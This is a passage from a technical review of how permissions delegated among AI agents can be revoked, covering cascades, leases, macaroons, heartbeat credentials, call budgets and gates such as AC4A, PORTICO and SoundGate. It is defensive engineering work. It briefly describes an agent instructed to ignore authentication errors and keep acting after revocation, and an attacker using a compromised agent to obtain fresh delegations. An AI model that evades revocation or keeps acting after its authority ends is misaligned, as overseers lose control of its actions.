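The 25 LangGraph combinations came from seven fixed workflow families and a grid of 18 customer-support cases. Liu and colleagues ran each combination 20 times, for a total of 500 runs and 2,000 signed delegations. Besides the 13 combinations with shared agents, they found 8 in which the sharing crossed organizations.

In a replay of 320 withdrawals where the affected agent had another parent, VERA's rule preserved the shared agent every time, while a tree cascade always removed it. Over a larger set of 1,960 withdrawals, the tree cascade removed exactly the right agents 35.7% of the time. A cascade limited to one organization did so 49% of the time, and it missed agents in all 880 cases where the agents that should have been removed spanned more than one organization.

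These figures are less impressive than they look. Liu and colleagues chose the 320 cases because a second parent existed, and they counted an agent as correctly preserved whenever any parent remained, so a working implementation of their rule would almost certainly pass. The repeated runs were deterministic, so if the cases were spread evenly, only 16 of the 320 withdrawals were distinct. The experiment is useful evidence that ordinary agent software can record the necessary delegations and that the program computes the sets correctly, but it doesn't test whether the rule matches what companies want.

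Liu and colleagues also generated 200 random graphs in which some agents had several parents, and selected the delegations to withdraw in five ways. Depending on the method, a tree cascade removed too many agents for 63.5% to 100% of the selected delegations. In another set of generated graphs, the average number of agents removed unnecessarily rose from 5.9 in the smallest, sparsest graphs to 79.7 in the largest, densest ones. A cascade can therefore remove many agents unnecessarily in a large graph with many shared agents. But Liu and colleagues constructed these graphs, as they did the workflows, so neither shows how common such sharing is in deployment.

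They did examine some software written by other people, extracting 47 graphs from 28 LangGraph applications on GitHub. Of these graphs, 31 had a node with more than one parent. However, the graphs show which step of a program can follow which, and one step following another does not mean that the first gave the second permission. An application could have many steps with more than one parent and still use a single credential for all of them. Companies' records of permissions actually granted and withdrawn would be much better evidence.

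### When a surviving path is not enough

VERA assumes that one parent is enough to support a permission. Liu and colleagues say that companies requiring approval from all parents, or from a minimum number of them, need a different rule. If the company required both grants, VERA's rule would leave two permissions in place on Tuesday that should have been revoked.

Even when one parent is enough, the parents may have granted different permissions. The finance agent might have allowed payments up to €50,000 and the procurement agent only up to €5,000. After Tuesday, the invoice agent should keep its access but with the lower limit. System R handles a simpler version of this by tracking each privilege separately, so a user can keep the right to read a table and lose the right to insert rows. A permission system for agents would have to do the same for amounts, suppliers and dates, or an agent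 could keep a broad permission when only a much narrower grant still supports it.

The rule is harder to apply to deleted resources than to withdrawn grants. Two givers can supply the same permission, but the supplier folder is useful for its contents, so another folder may not be a substitute. The company would have to record in advance which substitutes are acceptable, such as an archived copy. System R had this problem with views, saved queries that behave like tables. Deleting a view also deletes any views built on it and revokes the grants on those views. The creator of a view that uses two tables needs privileges on both, so a second table does not replace the first. Similarly, when access requires both a grant and a folder, another giver cannot make up for a missing folder.

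Existing work also doesn't move automatically to a surviving grant. If the invoice agent began a task under the finance agent's authority and that authority is withdrawn, someone or something has to switch the task to the procurement agent's authority. Zhu and Wang propose recording every support set for a running agent and which one it is using. When a grant in the set being used ends, the agent may continue only after the system switches it, in a single step, to a set that doesn't include the withdrawn grant. They account separately for messages and tasks the agent sent out under the old set. VERA seems to need this addition, since otherwise an agent could be entitled to continue while still presenting a token from the giver whose grant was withdrawn.

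Liu and colleagues leave another part of the system to deliver revocations, so the bank's answer is exact only for the revocations that have reached it. System R allowed a delay even inside one database. It checked a user's authority over a table once per transaction, so a revocation after that check had no effect until the transaction ended.

The rule is weakest after a compromise. Suppose the company withdrew the finance agent's grant because an attacker had taken control of that agent. The invoice agent has been working with the finance agent for days and may have false bank details in its notes, but it stays active because it still has a path through the procurement agent. The attacker might even have created that path by using the finance agent to persuade the procurement agent to delegate to the invoice agent. System R's timestamps would detect circular support, but they would not detect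 this arrangement, because the procurement agent's authority is independent of the finance agent's.

Liu and colleagues accept that removing everything an agent holds can be the right response to a stolen key. In the invoice example, the company could put a prohibition on both the invoice agent and the payment agent, check what they had done under the finance agent's influence, and lift the prohibition if the two agents were sound. The procurement agent's grant would still be on record, so nobody would need to issue it again. For a routine reorganization, where nobody suspects the agents, the surviving-path rule is the better default, provided the company has recorded that either grant alone is enough.

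## The case for access that lapses unless it is renewed

A cascade or a surviving-path check can determine who should lose access, but the decision still has to reach the bank where the payment agent runs. Some designers avoid sending it by granting access for a short time and renewing it repeatedly. The company can then withdraw access by refusing the next renewal. On Tuesday, it would not have to find the payment agent or wait for the bank to acknowledge a message.

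### Leases on files

The idea comes from *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989), which describes work on a system where workstations kept copies of files from a central server. The copies saved time, but they went out of date when somebody changed the original. The server could send every workstation a notice of each change, but a workstation that had crashed or lost its connection would miss it. If workstations checked with the server before every read, the copies would save little time.

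A lease gives its holder specified rights over something for a limited period. While a workstation holds a lease on a file, the server doesn't let anyone change the file without that workstation's approval. In Gray and Cheriton's example, a workstation gets a 10-second lease on a program. If it runs the program again after 5 seconds, it uses its own copy without contacting the server. To run the program after the 10 seconds are up, it must renew the lease and fetch the new version if there is one. When somebody installs a new version, the server requests approval from the leaseholders. If one of them doesn't respond, the server waits for that lease to expire before making the change.

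Shorter leases need more renewals, but renewal traffic falls quickly as the term grows. If a workstation reads a file *R* times per second and the lease lasts *t* seconds, each renewal covers an average of 1 + *Rt* reads. In Gray and Cheriton's measurements *R* was 0.864, so a 10-second lease covers about 9.6 reads and cuts the checking traffic to roughly a tenth of what it would be if every read were checked. The total load on the server was then only 4.5% higher than with leases that never expire, so longer terms could reduce it only slightly more. The measurements came from one workstation recompiling one program, and an agent's pattern of calls may be quite different.

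Gray and Cheriton also describe a shortcut that is very close to revoking access by not renewing it. Everyone reads standard commands and libraries, and hardly anyone changes them, so the server regularly broadcasts a lease renewal for these files to all workstations. To change a file, the server leaves its lease out of the next broadcast and waits for the lease to expire. It doesn't need to contact any workstation or know which ones have a copy.

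File leases give a stronger guarantee than leases on an agent's access usually do. The file server waits for the leases to end before it changes the file, so no workstation ever reads an old version. A company that withdraws an agent's permission normally wants that to take effect immediately, but the agent's token keeps working until it expires. The lease only limits how long that lasts. A company could keep the stronger guarantee for deletions. On Wednesday, the file system could delay deleting the supplier folder for up to a minute, until the invoice agent's lease on it ran out.

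Regular renewal also corrects earlier mistakes. If two servers handling separate withdrawals had both left the invoice agent's access in place, the authorization server would find no current grant at the next renewal and refuse to renew it.

Leases could also cut off the forgotten chatbots that a cascade never reaches, but only if a person has to confirm the renewal. A program that renews its own token every minute can keep doing so for years after everyone has forgotten it. A company could combine a 60-second token with a grant that lapses after 90 days unless the agent's owner confirms it is still needed.

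### Tokens that agents can pass on by themselves

An agent that creates helpers in the middle of a task may need to give them part of its permission without contacting a server. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2017; first presented in 2014) describes a token that allows this. The token, called a macaroon, carries a list of conditions, or caveats, which must all hold when somebody uses it. It relies on HMAC, which combines a secret key with a message to produce a short code that nobody can compute without the key.

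Suppose the payment tool has a secret key *K*. It makes a macaroon by choosing a random identifier and computing

*s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, identifier).

The invoice agent receives the identifier and *s*₀. To make a weaker token for the payment agent, it adds a caveat such as "only payments to Supplier 12" and computes

*s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, caveat).

It passes on the identifier, the caveat and *s*₁, but not *s*₀. The payment agent can add more caveats in the same way, but it can't remove the existing one, because that would require *s*₀, which it can't compute from *s*₁. When the payment agent uses the token, the payment tool recomputes the chain from *K* and checks that the final code matches and that every caveat is met. The tool needs no record of the new token before then.

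Because every caveat must hold, a child token can't outlast its parent. If the invoice agent's macaroon expires at 10:01 and the agent adds a caveat that allows use until 10:05, the new token still fails after 10:01. In slides on using macaroons with OAuth, Madden (2024) likewise gives the expiry as the earliest of the original time and any added later.

Biscuit, a newer format, also lets a holder narrow a token without contacting the issuer. This makes revocation harder, because the issuer may have no record of the tokens derived from those it issued. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper written for the OpenID Foundation, South (2025) compares such formats with OAuth token exchange, in which an agent asks the authorization server for a narrower token for its helper. Token exchange slows each hand-off but makes revocation simpler. For tokens that agents narrow on their own, South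 finds no clear and immediate way to pass a revocation down the chain, and calls the problem "largely unsolved".

South describes standards that could help, such as the Shared Signals Framework, which lets organizations notify each other of security events in near real time. But nobody can yet guarantee that a revocation reaches the whole system promptly, so South recommends limiting beforehand how much a credential can do.

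Birgisson and colleagues suggest several ways to revoke macaroons. The simplest is to have them expire after a few seconds, which is practical because making new ones takes little computation. Another is to add a caveat that requires fresh proof from a revocation-checking service. This reintroduces a server that the agent must contact, and a withdrawn permission can keep working for as long as the payment tool accepts an old proof as fresh.

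### How many calls a revoked agent can still make

Suppose an agent makes *v* calls per second and its credential lasts *T* seconds. In the worst case, the agent renews the credential just before the company withdraws its permission, and can then make up to

*v* × *T*

further calls. If the withdrawal is equally likely to come at any point in the term, the average is half that. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, uses this product to measure how exposed a system is to fast agents. A person who clicks once a second could make 60 unauthorized calls during a 60-second lifetime. An agent that makes 100 calls a second could make 6,000, and one that makes 10,000 a second could make 600,000.

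Credential lifetimes can also add up along a chain of agents. Suppose the finance agent delegates to the invoice agent, which delegates to the payment agent, which now delegates to a fourth agent that files receipts. Each agent holds a 60-second credential and renews the next agent's. The company renews the finance agent's credential and decides a moment later to withdraw it. The finance agent can still renew the invoice agent's credential at the 59th second, the invoice agent can renew the payment agent's just before the second minute is up, and the payment agent can renew the receipts agent's just before the third. The receipts agent can therefore keep its access for almost four minutes after the company's decision.

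Let *e*ₖ be the time after the withdrawal at which the *k*-th agent's credential expires. The first expires by *T*, and each child can receive a full new term just before its parent lapses, so

*e*₁ ≤ *T* and *e*ₖ ≤ *e*ₖ₋₁ + *T*, which gives *e*ₙ ≤ *nT*.

If access lasts 60 seconds at each of four levels, the receipts agent could keep working for almost 240 seconds after the company withdrew the authority it depends on. If each of the four agents makes 100 calls a second, together they could make up to 100 × (60 + 120 + 180 + 240) = 60,000 calls after the withdrawal.

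The solution is to cap each child's expiry at its parent's. Then *e*ₖ ≤ *e*ₖ₋₁ at every level, so no credential outlasts the first one and all four agents stop within 60 seconds. They can still make 24,000 calls between them, but adding more levels no longer lengthens the delay. Macaroons apply the cap automatically, but an authorization server that issues ordinary tokens would have to look up the parent's expiry each time.

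The cap does mean more renewals. If the invoice agent has 5 seconds left when it delegates to the payment agent, the payment agent gets only 5 seconds. To grant more time, the invoice agent would have to renew its own credential first. In a long chain, each renewal at the top would have to pass down through every level before the credentials below expire.

### Credentials that need a heartbeat

Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, describes a design in which a parent agent keeps its children's credentials alive. Every few seconds the parent signs a short message, or heartbeat, and a child must include a recent heartbeat whenever it uses a tool. If an operator shuts down the parent, the heartbeats stop and the children soon lose access, even if nobody can reach them. It works as follows:

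1. When a parent creates a child, it derives the child's signing key from its own keys. It also issues a credential containing a fingerprint of the child's name and the parent's public heartbeat key, which ties the child to that parent.
2. The parent divides time into numbered intervals, which Deochake recommends setting at 10 seconds. In each interval it signs a fingerprint of its public heartbeat key and the interval's number, and sends the result to its children.
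3. When a child calls a tool, the tool's server sends it a random number. The child signs that number together with its latest heartbeat.
4. The server checks that the heartbeat is recent, that the parent signed it, that the child's credential belongs to that parent, and that the child signed the reply.

The server needs only its own clock and a saved copy of the parent's public key for these checks, so they work even when it can't reach an authorization server. If the server accepts heartbeats up to *W* seconds old, the parent sends one every Δ seconds, and their clocks differ by at most *ε* seconds, the children lose access within *W* + Δ + *ε* seconds. With *W* set to 30 seconds and Δ at the recommended 10 seconds, that is 40 + *ε* seconds.

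#### The tests

Deochake tested the design on 49 agents in four levels, with one root, three coordinators, 15 workers and 30 sub-workers. After he stopped the root, all 48 others lost access within the predicted limit of 20 seconds. The slowest coordinator and the slowest worker each took 16.0 seconds, and the slowest sub-worker took 15.4.

The verification procedure in the paper checks a heartbeat from only one parent. That alone would not produce this result, because the coordinators could still sign heartbeats for their workers after the root was gone, even though they could no longer use tools themselves. Deochake also writes that verification takes more signatures as the hierarchy gets deeper, so the server presumably checks every ancestor. The timings fit this, since the delays would have added up if each level had stopped only after the one above it.

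In another test, five workers used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to decide on tool calls. After Deochake killed their parent, workers with ordinary OAuth tokens made 175 more calls in the 44.7 seconds before the measurement ended. Workers with heartbeat-bound credentials made 48 more calls in 11.9 seconds and then none. Both groups made about four calls a second, so the heartbeats led to fewer calls only by reducing *T*.

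Deochake also instructed an agent to ignore authentication errors and carry on. With a defence that filtered the agent's prompts and outputs, the agent made 20 successful calls after revocation. With heartbeats, it kept trying, but the server refused all 10 attempts. This is an advantage over asking an agent to stop, although any credential that the server checks would offer the same protection once it expired.

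Heartbeats added little overhead. Five software tasks took 19,700 milliseconds in total with heartbeats and 19,561 without, an increase of 0.71%. Each model call took between 1.3 and 8.9 seconds, so the 139-millisecond difference could easily be chance. A separate measurement, which found that authentication took about 6.5 milliseconds per tool call, is better evidence that the overhead is low.

Deochake reports a 90-fold reduction in the time revoked agents keep their access, from 3,600 seconds to 40, compared with OAuth tokens that last an hour and work until they expire. The reduction would be 7.5-fold against five-minute credentials and only 1.5-fold against the invoice agent's 60-second token. A company with a reliable authorization server could get most of the benefit by shortening its tokens. Heartbeats are more useful when agents and tools often lose contact with that server but can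 still reach each other.

#### What heartbeats don't cover

The parent renews its children's access by sending heartbeats, so the children depend on those messages arriving. In a simulation where 10% of heartbeats went missing at random, servers wrongly refused only 0.15% of calls, because a child had to miss several heartbeats in a row before losing access. Real outages are rarely so random, and if delivery fails completely for 40 seconds, every child stops. The parent can send heartbeats in advance to cover an outage, but the children can then keep working for longer after the parent shuts down.

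The design also needs accurate clocks. If the server's clock is 30 seconds slow, the server accepts old heartbeats for longer, and the delay rises from 40 seconds to 70. Gray and Cheriton's leases have a similar weakness, since a workstation with a slow clock can use a lease that has already expired.

An attacker who steals the parent's heartbeat key can keep the children alive until somebody tells the tool servers to stop trusting that key. Deochake therefore recommends keeping the key in protected hardware. Protected hardware doesn't help if the parent itself is compromised, because the parent keeps sending heartbeats until somebody notices and stops it.

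Revoking one child is also harder than stopping the whole group. On Tuesday the finance agent would still be running, so it would have to stop sending heartbeats to the invoice agent but keep sending them to its other children. All its children receive the same heartbeat, so the invoice agent could probably keep its access by getting a copy from one of them. Deochake's model also gives each child only one parent, so the invoice agent would need a separate credential from the procurement agent, and that credential would keep working, as in Sweeney's design.

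### A budget of calls

South argues that expiry times work poorly for fast agents and proposes limiting the number of operations instead. Parakhin, an engineer at the identity company Okta, develops this into a credential that is valid for *n* calls. After that, the agent must ask the authority for a new credential, and the authority refuses if it has withdrawn the permission.

If an agent can make *n* calls between renewals and has used *k* of them when its permission is withdrawn, it has *n* − *k* left, which is at most *n*. A faster agent uses them up sooner but doesn't get any more. The drawback is that the agent must renew once every *n* calls, which adds a renewal to 2% of calls with a budget of 50 and to 10% with a budget of 10.

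Parakhin compared four methods in a simulation that divides time into ticks. One agent updates customer records at a steady 100 calls per tick, and the authority withdraws the agent's permission at the start.

| Method | Setting in the model | Unauthorized calls |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry time | The credential lasts 60 ticks | 6,000 |
| "Check-on-use" | The agent checks every 23 ticks, plus 1 tick for the message | 2,400 |
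| Immediate notice | The message takes 5 ticks to arrive | 500 |
| Budget | 50 calls | 50 |

These figures follow almost entirely from the settings. The first three are the delay multiplied by 100, and the last is the budget. Ten runs gave identical results because nothing in this scenario was random. The exact match between prediction and result mainly shows that the program multiplies correctly, though Parakhin presents it as confirmation. The name "check-on-use" is misleading because the agent makes 2,300 calls between checks. A gate that checked every call could stop the agent much sooner.

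The comparison also leaves out how often the agent has to renew. At 100 calls per tick, a budget of 50 calls lasts half a tick, so in normal operation the agent renews 120 times during the life of one 60-tick credential. A credential that lasted half a tick would also limit the agent to 50 unauthorized calls. For an agent that makes calls at a steady, known rate of *v* per tick, a budget of *n* calls is equivalent to a lifetime of *n*/*v* ticks. The budget is better when the rate is unknown or the agent suddenly speeds up, perhaps because an attacker has taken it over.

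In another of Parakhin's scenarios, ten banking agents in a delegation chain three levels deep each acted with a probability of one half per tick. They made an average of 32.3 unauthorized calls with a budget of 60 calls, and 29.9 with a 120-tick lifetime. The two limits were about equally strict, because 60 calls take an average of 120 ticks at half a call per tick. The results varied much more from run to run with the budget.

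In the last scenario, an agent speeds up and a monitoring system revokes it automatically. The budget allowed an average of 16 unauthorized calls, while the expiry time allowed about 2,951. But Parakhin gave the time-limited credentials a lifetime of 3,000 ticks in a 300-tick simulation, so they could not expire before it ended.

With only a budget, a chatbot that nobody uses could still have 50 calls left years later. Adding a lease means that an idle credential eventually expires, and that the agent can make at most *n* or *v* × *T* unauthorized calls, whichever is smaller.

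### What can still go wrong

A single permitted call may do the damage. If each payment can be up to €5,000, a budget of 50 calls allows up to €250,000 in unauthorized payments. Parakhin concedes that an attacker could choose the most harmful calls. For payments, a budget in euros would make more sense than a budget in calls. The company could also let the invoice agent read 50 records per credential but make only one payment, so it would have to ask again before each further payment. Neither limit would cancel Friday's payment if the bank no longer checks the credential.

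The limit also applies to each credential separately. Four agents with 50 calls each can make 200 in total, and an agent that can give every new helper a fresh budget has no fixed limit. The company could fix this by deducting whatever an agent gives a helper from the agent's own budget. If the invoice agent has 50 calls and gives the payment agent 20, it keeps 30, and the total stays at 50 however many agents share the work.

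A limit on the number of calls also requires something to count them. In Parakhin's simulation the agent tracks its own remaining calls, which doesn't protect against an agent that an attacker controls. The tool's server could count instead, but if several servers accept the same credential, they have to share the count or the agent can use its full allowance at each one. Sharing the count means contacting another server during the call, which many of these designs try to avoid.

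Renewal services also fail, and short leases make the failures worse. An agent can work through a 10-minute outage only if its credential has at least 10 minutes left when the outage begins. If the company withdrew access with that much time left, an agent making 100 calls a second could make at least 60,000 unauthorized calls before the credential expired, so the company can't have both a short exposure and a long tolerance for outages. Short leases also increase the load on the renewal service, because 10,000 agents make about 167 renewals a second with 60-second tokens, compared with about 3 with one-hour tokens.

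Short leases were an easy choice for Gray and Cheriton because a failure at most briefly delayed access to a file. Stopping an agent can do much more damage. Deochake argues for refusing access by default when a rogue agent could do irreversible harm, which seems correct for payments. An agent that is dangerous to interrupt, such as the fraud monitor, could reasonably have a longer lease.

Finally, a lease doesn't detect that a resource has been deleted. After Wednesday's deletion, the authorization server can keep renewing the invoice agent's payment token every minute. To prevent this, the company would have to connect the folder to the grant, as with a cascade, and make the server check for the folder at each renewal. The agent would then lose its payment access within a minute of the deletion, without anyone sending a message or starting a cascade. But it would also lose access if the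 file server was briefly offline during a renewal, unless the authorization server could distinguish a missing folder from one it couldn't reach.

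## The case for checking every action where it takes effect

A lease lets an agent keep acting until its next renewal. The remaining answer removes that delay with a gate outside the agent that looks up current permissions before each action takes effect, regardless of what token the agent holds or what it has concluded about its own permission. On Tuesday the company would change one record and the invoice agent's next payment would fail, whereas a timed credential would keep working until it expired. The gate still needs a rule for who should have access, such as a cascade or a surviving path, but it applies the rule's latest result when each payment is made.

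### Permission that can end during use

Traditional access control decides once, when somebody opens a file or logs in. In *The UCONABC Usage Control Model*, Park and Sandhu extend this to usage control, which lets the system decide again during use. The decision can depend on authorizations, which concern the user and the resource; obligations, which the user must fulfill; and conditions, which are facts about the environment. For the payment agent, the authorization would be its grant, an obligation might be to record an order number before each payment, and a condition might be that the supplier folder still exists.

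Using a permission can also change the facts it depends on. If the agent has a total spending limit of €5,000 and pays €3,000, a second payment of €3,000 should fail even though nobody has revoked the permission.

The survey *Usage Control Specification, Enforcement, and Robustness* (2022) distinguishes conditions that must hold before a resource is used from those that must hold throughout its use. If an ongoing condition fails, the system can revoke access. The company could write the link between the folder and the permission to make payments into its policy, though someone would still have to decide that the link belongs there. Wednesday's deletion would then stop payments without anyone revoking the permission.

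News of a change has to reach the place where the action happens. *Integrating Usage Control into Distributed Ledger Technology for Internet of Things Privacy* (2023) describes a common route. Attribute managers collect the current facts, a policy decision point checks the request against the policy and those facts, and a policy enforcement point receives the decision and permits or blocks the action. In the invoice example, the enforcement point would sit in front of the payment tool.

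The decision point can fetch the facts for every request or keep its own copy. Fetched facts are as current as their source, but each request requires a query. A local copy is faster, but somebody has to keep it up to date. Zhang and colleagues (2008) built a prototype that spread changes between a central repository and decision points in several places. If an update goes missing, such a system can enforce outdated permissions.

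Some uses, such as a data feed that stays open for hours, involve no further requests to check. *Lawful and Accountable Personal Data Processing with GDPR-based Access and Usage Control* (2025) describes an extension called UCON+, which continuously monitors the facts a permission depends on and re-evaluates the permission when one of them changes. Continuous access evaluation applies this idea between organizations. When an identity provider disables an account, it uses a standard such as the Shared Signals Framework to notify the services where the account is in use, and they reconsider its open sessions without waiting for a token to expire. This works only with services that receive the signals and act on them.

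The decision can also limit what an agent may do without stopping it entirely. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) addresses how much freedom to act the current evidence still justifies. On Wednesday, the company might let the invoice agent keep preparing payments but require a person to send them.

### Permissions attached to resources

A gate can check an action only if it can determine which permission the action needs. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) describes a system that does this for agents that call programming interfaces and agents that operate web pages. Each application arranges its resources in a hierarchy. A calendar might divide into years, months and days, and permission for a year covers everything inside it. A permission pairs a place in the hierarchy with an action, such as reading June 2026.

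When the agent makes a call, a function supplied by the application translates the call and its arguments into the permissions it needs. For each kind of action, AC4A then subtracts what the agent already holds:

Remaining = Need ∖ (Have₁ ∪ Have₂ ∪ …)

AC4A allows a call only if the agent's permissions cover everything the call needs. If an agent needs to read June and July but has permission only for June, the call fails and the user's dashboard shows that permission for July was missing. AC4A repeats this check at every call, so removing a permission takes effect at the next one. On web pages, it covers the parts the agent has no permission to use, and recalculates whenever the page or the permissions change.

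In Sharma and Grossman's main demonstration of AC4A, an agent books a flight. The agent could search for flights but could not book one until the user granted permission to create that particular booking. When it then tried to read the user's credit card details, AC4A blocked it. Sharma and Grossman triggered the forbidden requests deliberately and report no error rates or delays, so the demonstration suggests that the design can work with real applications but doesn't show how often it would go wrong.

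Removing a permission doesn't always remove the access it gave. If a user grants an agent access to events in October 2026 and later grants access to the whole year, both permissions stay on record, and removing one may leave the other covering the same events. Sharma and Grossman leave it to the user to manage such overlaps. If the user grants the year first, AC4A flags a later grant for October as redundant. If the user then skips the October grant, removing the year-wide permission also removes access to October. System R had a similar problem when it ignored duplicate grants.

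AC4A also treats resource names as plain text and does not check that the resources exist. When the supplier folder disappears on Wednesday, permission to read it would remain and would presumably apply to any new folder with the same name.

Sharma and Grossman consider the translation from calls to permissions the most serious practical limitation. If the translation function lists only January for a call that reads until mid-February, AC4A enforces the wrong limit. On web pages, anything missing from the configuration file stays visible to the agent. Outsiders can write these files. Sharma and Grossman wrote one for Outlook's calendar without Microsoft's involvement, but a page redesign can break it.

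Permissions in AC4A last until somebody removes them. A user who lets an agent change one appointment has also let it delete another appointment on the same date a week later. Checking every call doesn't prevent this, because the permission is still valid.

### Access that ends with the subtask

*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) addresses this leftover permission in coding agents. Its system, PORTICO, sits between the agent and its tools and works from a contract that someone writes for each task. The contract lists what the agent may use from the start, what it may ask for, when extra access ends and what is always forbidden.

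In his running example, the agent has to carry a new timeout setting from one file of a program into another:

1. The agent starts with the first file, its test file and the command that runs the tests.
2. It asks for the second file. The contract allows this on request, so PORTICO issues handles, which are references the agent must use to read or change that file.
3. The agent edits the file through its handles.
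4. The tests pass, and PORTICO closes the grant. The handles disappear from the agent's list of options.
5. If the agent tries an old handle anyway, PORTICO refuses before anything happens.

The agent may still remember the file's name, but the name alone gives it no access. Each handle also belongs to one grant, so a later grant for the same file produces new handles and the old ones stay invalid. PORTICO closes a grant only on trusted evidence, such as a test that PORTICO itself launched. The grant stays open if the agent only writes that it has finished.

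Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with an otherwise identical system that never closed its grants. In ten runs where the agent tried to reread a file after the grant should have ended, PORTICO refused all ten attempts and the other system allowed all ten. In six scripted cases where the script tried to write through an old handle, PORTICO blocked every write and the other system carried out every one. Six further cases with a live model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, had the same results for network requests and for changes to files and version-control data.

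These results were almost certain in advance because the comparison system is designed to keep its handles alive. They confirm that PORTICO does what its rules require, but they don't show how often agents misuse leftover access. On 14 tasks in real software projects, no agent did anything forbidden under any of the six systems tested, including one that gave agents full access.

The more informative result is that agents completed fewer tasks under PORTICO. On a set of 37 tasks that often needed extra files, each run five times, agents completed 161 of 185 runs under PORTICO and 180 under a fixed list of allowed resources. In a separate test on real projects, they completed 31 of 42 under PORTICO and all 42 when grants stayed open. Santos-Grueiro attributes the second gap to contracts that closed access too early or gave no way to reopen it, and to agents that didn't ask again. An unfinished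 task is at least easy to notice, and the agent can finish it once someone corrects the contract.

### Actions that land after a stop

A company that withdraws access will often also cancel the agent's current run. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested whether cancelling a run stops the agent's actions in six frameworks for building agents (LangGraph, its JavaScript version LangGraph.js, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, the OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI). He built small workflows without a language model, so that only the framework's behaviour could affect the result, and logged when each action took effect.

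Whether a cancellation stopped a tool depended on how the tool ran. Many tools run on a separate worker thread so that the rest of the program doesn't have to wait for them. In all five Python frameworks, cancelling the run did not stop such a thread, and its action took effect after the caller had received notice of the cancellation. Tools written as asynchronous code, which pauses at set points to let other work proceed, stopped cleanly in the three Python frameworks where Khan tested them. In LangGraph.js, even asynchronous tools kept running, because JavaScript cannot interrupt a promise, the object that represents unfinished work.

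Timeouts varied more:

- In LangGraph, LangGraph.js and Microsoft Agent Framework, an action could take effect after the caller had received a timeout error. The Python version of LangGraph and Microsoft Agent Framework have no timeout of their own for a whole run, so Khan set the deadline from outside.
- CrewAI kept the caller waiting past the deadline, let the action finish and only then reported the timeout.
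- The OpenAI Agents SDK stopped asynchronous tools cleanly and refused to set a timeout on tools it couldn't interrupt.
- LlamaIndex Workflows passed the test.

Khan also found that approval steps were less dependable than their documentation suggests.

On Tuesday, the company's dashboard could show the invoice agent's run as cancelled while a payment tool on a worker thread was still about to pay. These tests show that this can happen, but not how often. Khan also found 13 public reports of failures from users, which mainly confirm that the problem occurs outside his tests. The differences between frameworks also show that designers can avoid some of the problem.

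### A gate outside the framework

Khan's remedy is SoundGate, a separate program that must release each action before the tool performs it. Every action carries the name of its run and a key that stays the same if the agent tries the action again, such as "pay invoice 4711". SoundGate makes four guarantees about the actions that pass through it:

1. It holds an action that needs approval until someone decides.
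2. It never releases an action that someone has rejected.
3. It releases each action at most once, so a retry cannot pay the same invoice twice.
4. After a run is cancelled, it refuses anything that the run submits later.

The last guarantee covers the worker thread, which keeps running after the cancellation. When the thread submits the payment, SoundGate rejects the payment. With SoundGate in place, Khan reran the cancellation and timeout failures he had found in the six frameworks, and none of the late actions took effect.

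All of this depends on every action with an effect passing through the gate. The code that connects a Python tool to SoundGate is only 22 lines long, but a company has to find every tool that needs it, and one forgotten tool can act without being checked. Khan recommends having the operating system block the tools' other network connections, so that a forgotten tool fails with an error instead of making an unchecked payment. Tools that act through shared files or memory need further restrictions. The gate itself also needs scrutiny. During development, randomized tests exposed a fault that could have released the same action twice, and Khan fixed it.

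SoundGate tracks runs and decisions but doesn't record who granted what. To use it on Tuesday, the company would have to know which runs relied on the finance agent's grant and cancel them. If the procurement agent's grant was enough by itself, the company could then restart the work in a new run.

The rule against releasing an action twice also has a drawback. If the payment tool crashes after SoundGate releases a payment but before the money leaves, SoundGate will reject the retry as a duplicate. Someone would then have to check with the bank and submit the payment under a new key. This is probably the right way for payments to fail because, as with a cascade, the error is easy to notice.

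### Between the check and the write

Even a gate that checks every action can be out of date by the time the action happens. Suppose the invoice agent wants to save a supplier's new address in the supplier folder:

- At 10:00:00.000, the gate finds that the folder exists and allows the write.
- At 10:00:00.020, an employee deletes the folder.
- At 10:00:00.050, the write arrives.

The write is wrong even though the check was correct. Some storage systems would recreate the folder to hold the new file. A faster gate shortens the gap between the check and the write but doesn't remove it.

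An atomic check makes the check and the write a single step that nothing can interrupt, so the folder can't be deleted between them. If the folder is deleted before this step, the check fails and the agent writes nothing. If it is deleted afterward, the new address is deleted with it. This works when the same system controls the folder and performs the write, as a database does within a transaction.

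An atomic check can still approve the wrong action if it tests only a resource's name. Suppose the employee deletes the folder because it holds false account numbers, and a colleague creates a correct one under the same name. The agent then tries to save an old account number from its notes. A folder with the right name exists, so the check passes and the agent puts false data into the corrected folder. A version number prevents this error, provided the system never reuses one. If the agent read version 7 and the folder is now version 8, the gate can detect that the agent's information is old. PORTICO's handles do a similar job for grants. Zhou and Zhang's ZTAC system identifies the actual object before authorizing an operation, then checks at the time of use that the operation reaches that object.

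The folder can still change after the gate compares version numbers but before the agent's change is saved. A conditional write prevents this by comparing and writing in one step. The agent sends the new address with an instruction to save it only if the folder is still at version 7, and the storage system does both the check and the save. The folder doesn't have to stay locked while the agent decides what to do, which could take many seconds. If the write fails, the agent reads the folder again and reassesses the change.

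The condition detects only changes that alter the version number. Withdrawing the finance agent's grant doesn't change the folder, so the folder would stay at version 7 and the write would succeed. If the grants are in the same database, the company can give them version numbers too and require both numbers to match.

None of these methods fully covers a payment, because the folder is at the company and the money moves at the bank. The company can check the folder just before sending the payment and accept a gap of a fraction of a second. It could also delay the folder's deletion, as Gray and Cheriton's file server delayed changes until leases ended. The gate would take a short lease on the folder, send the payment and give up the lease once the bank confirmed. If the lease ran out before the bank replied, the company would have to find out whether the payment had gone through before trying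 again.

Both Santos-Grueiro and Khan acknowledge limits of this kind. PORTICO must either process withdrawals and actions strictly one at a time or recheck the handle immediately before the action takes effect. Otherwise, a withdrawal stops only actions that PORTICO has not yet permitted. SoundGate cannot recall a payment that it has already released. It also doesn't check whether the information behind an action is still current, so after Wednesday's deletion it would release a payment based on the invoice agent's old notes. Zhou and Zhang describe ToolFence, which checks where sensitive values in a call came from. A company could use such a check to reject any account number that didn't come from the current supplier records.

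### Delay, outages and services without a gate

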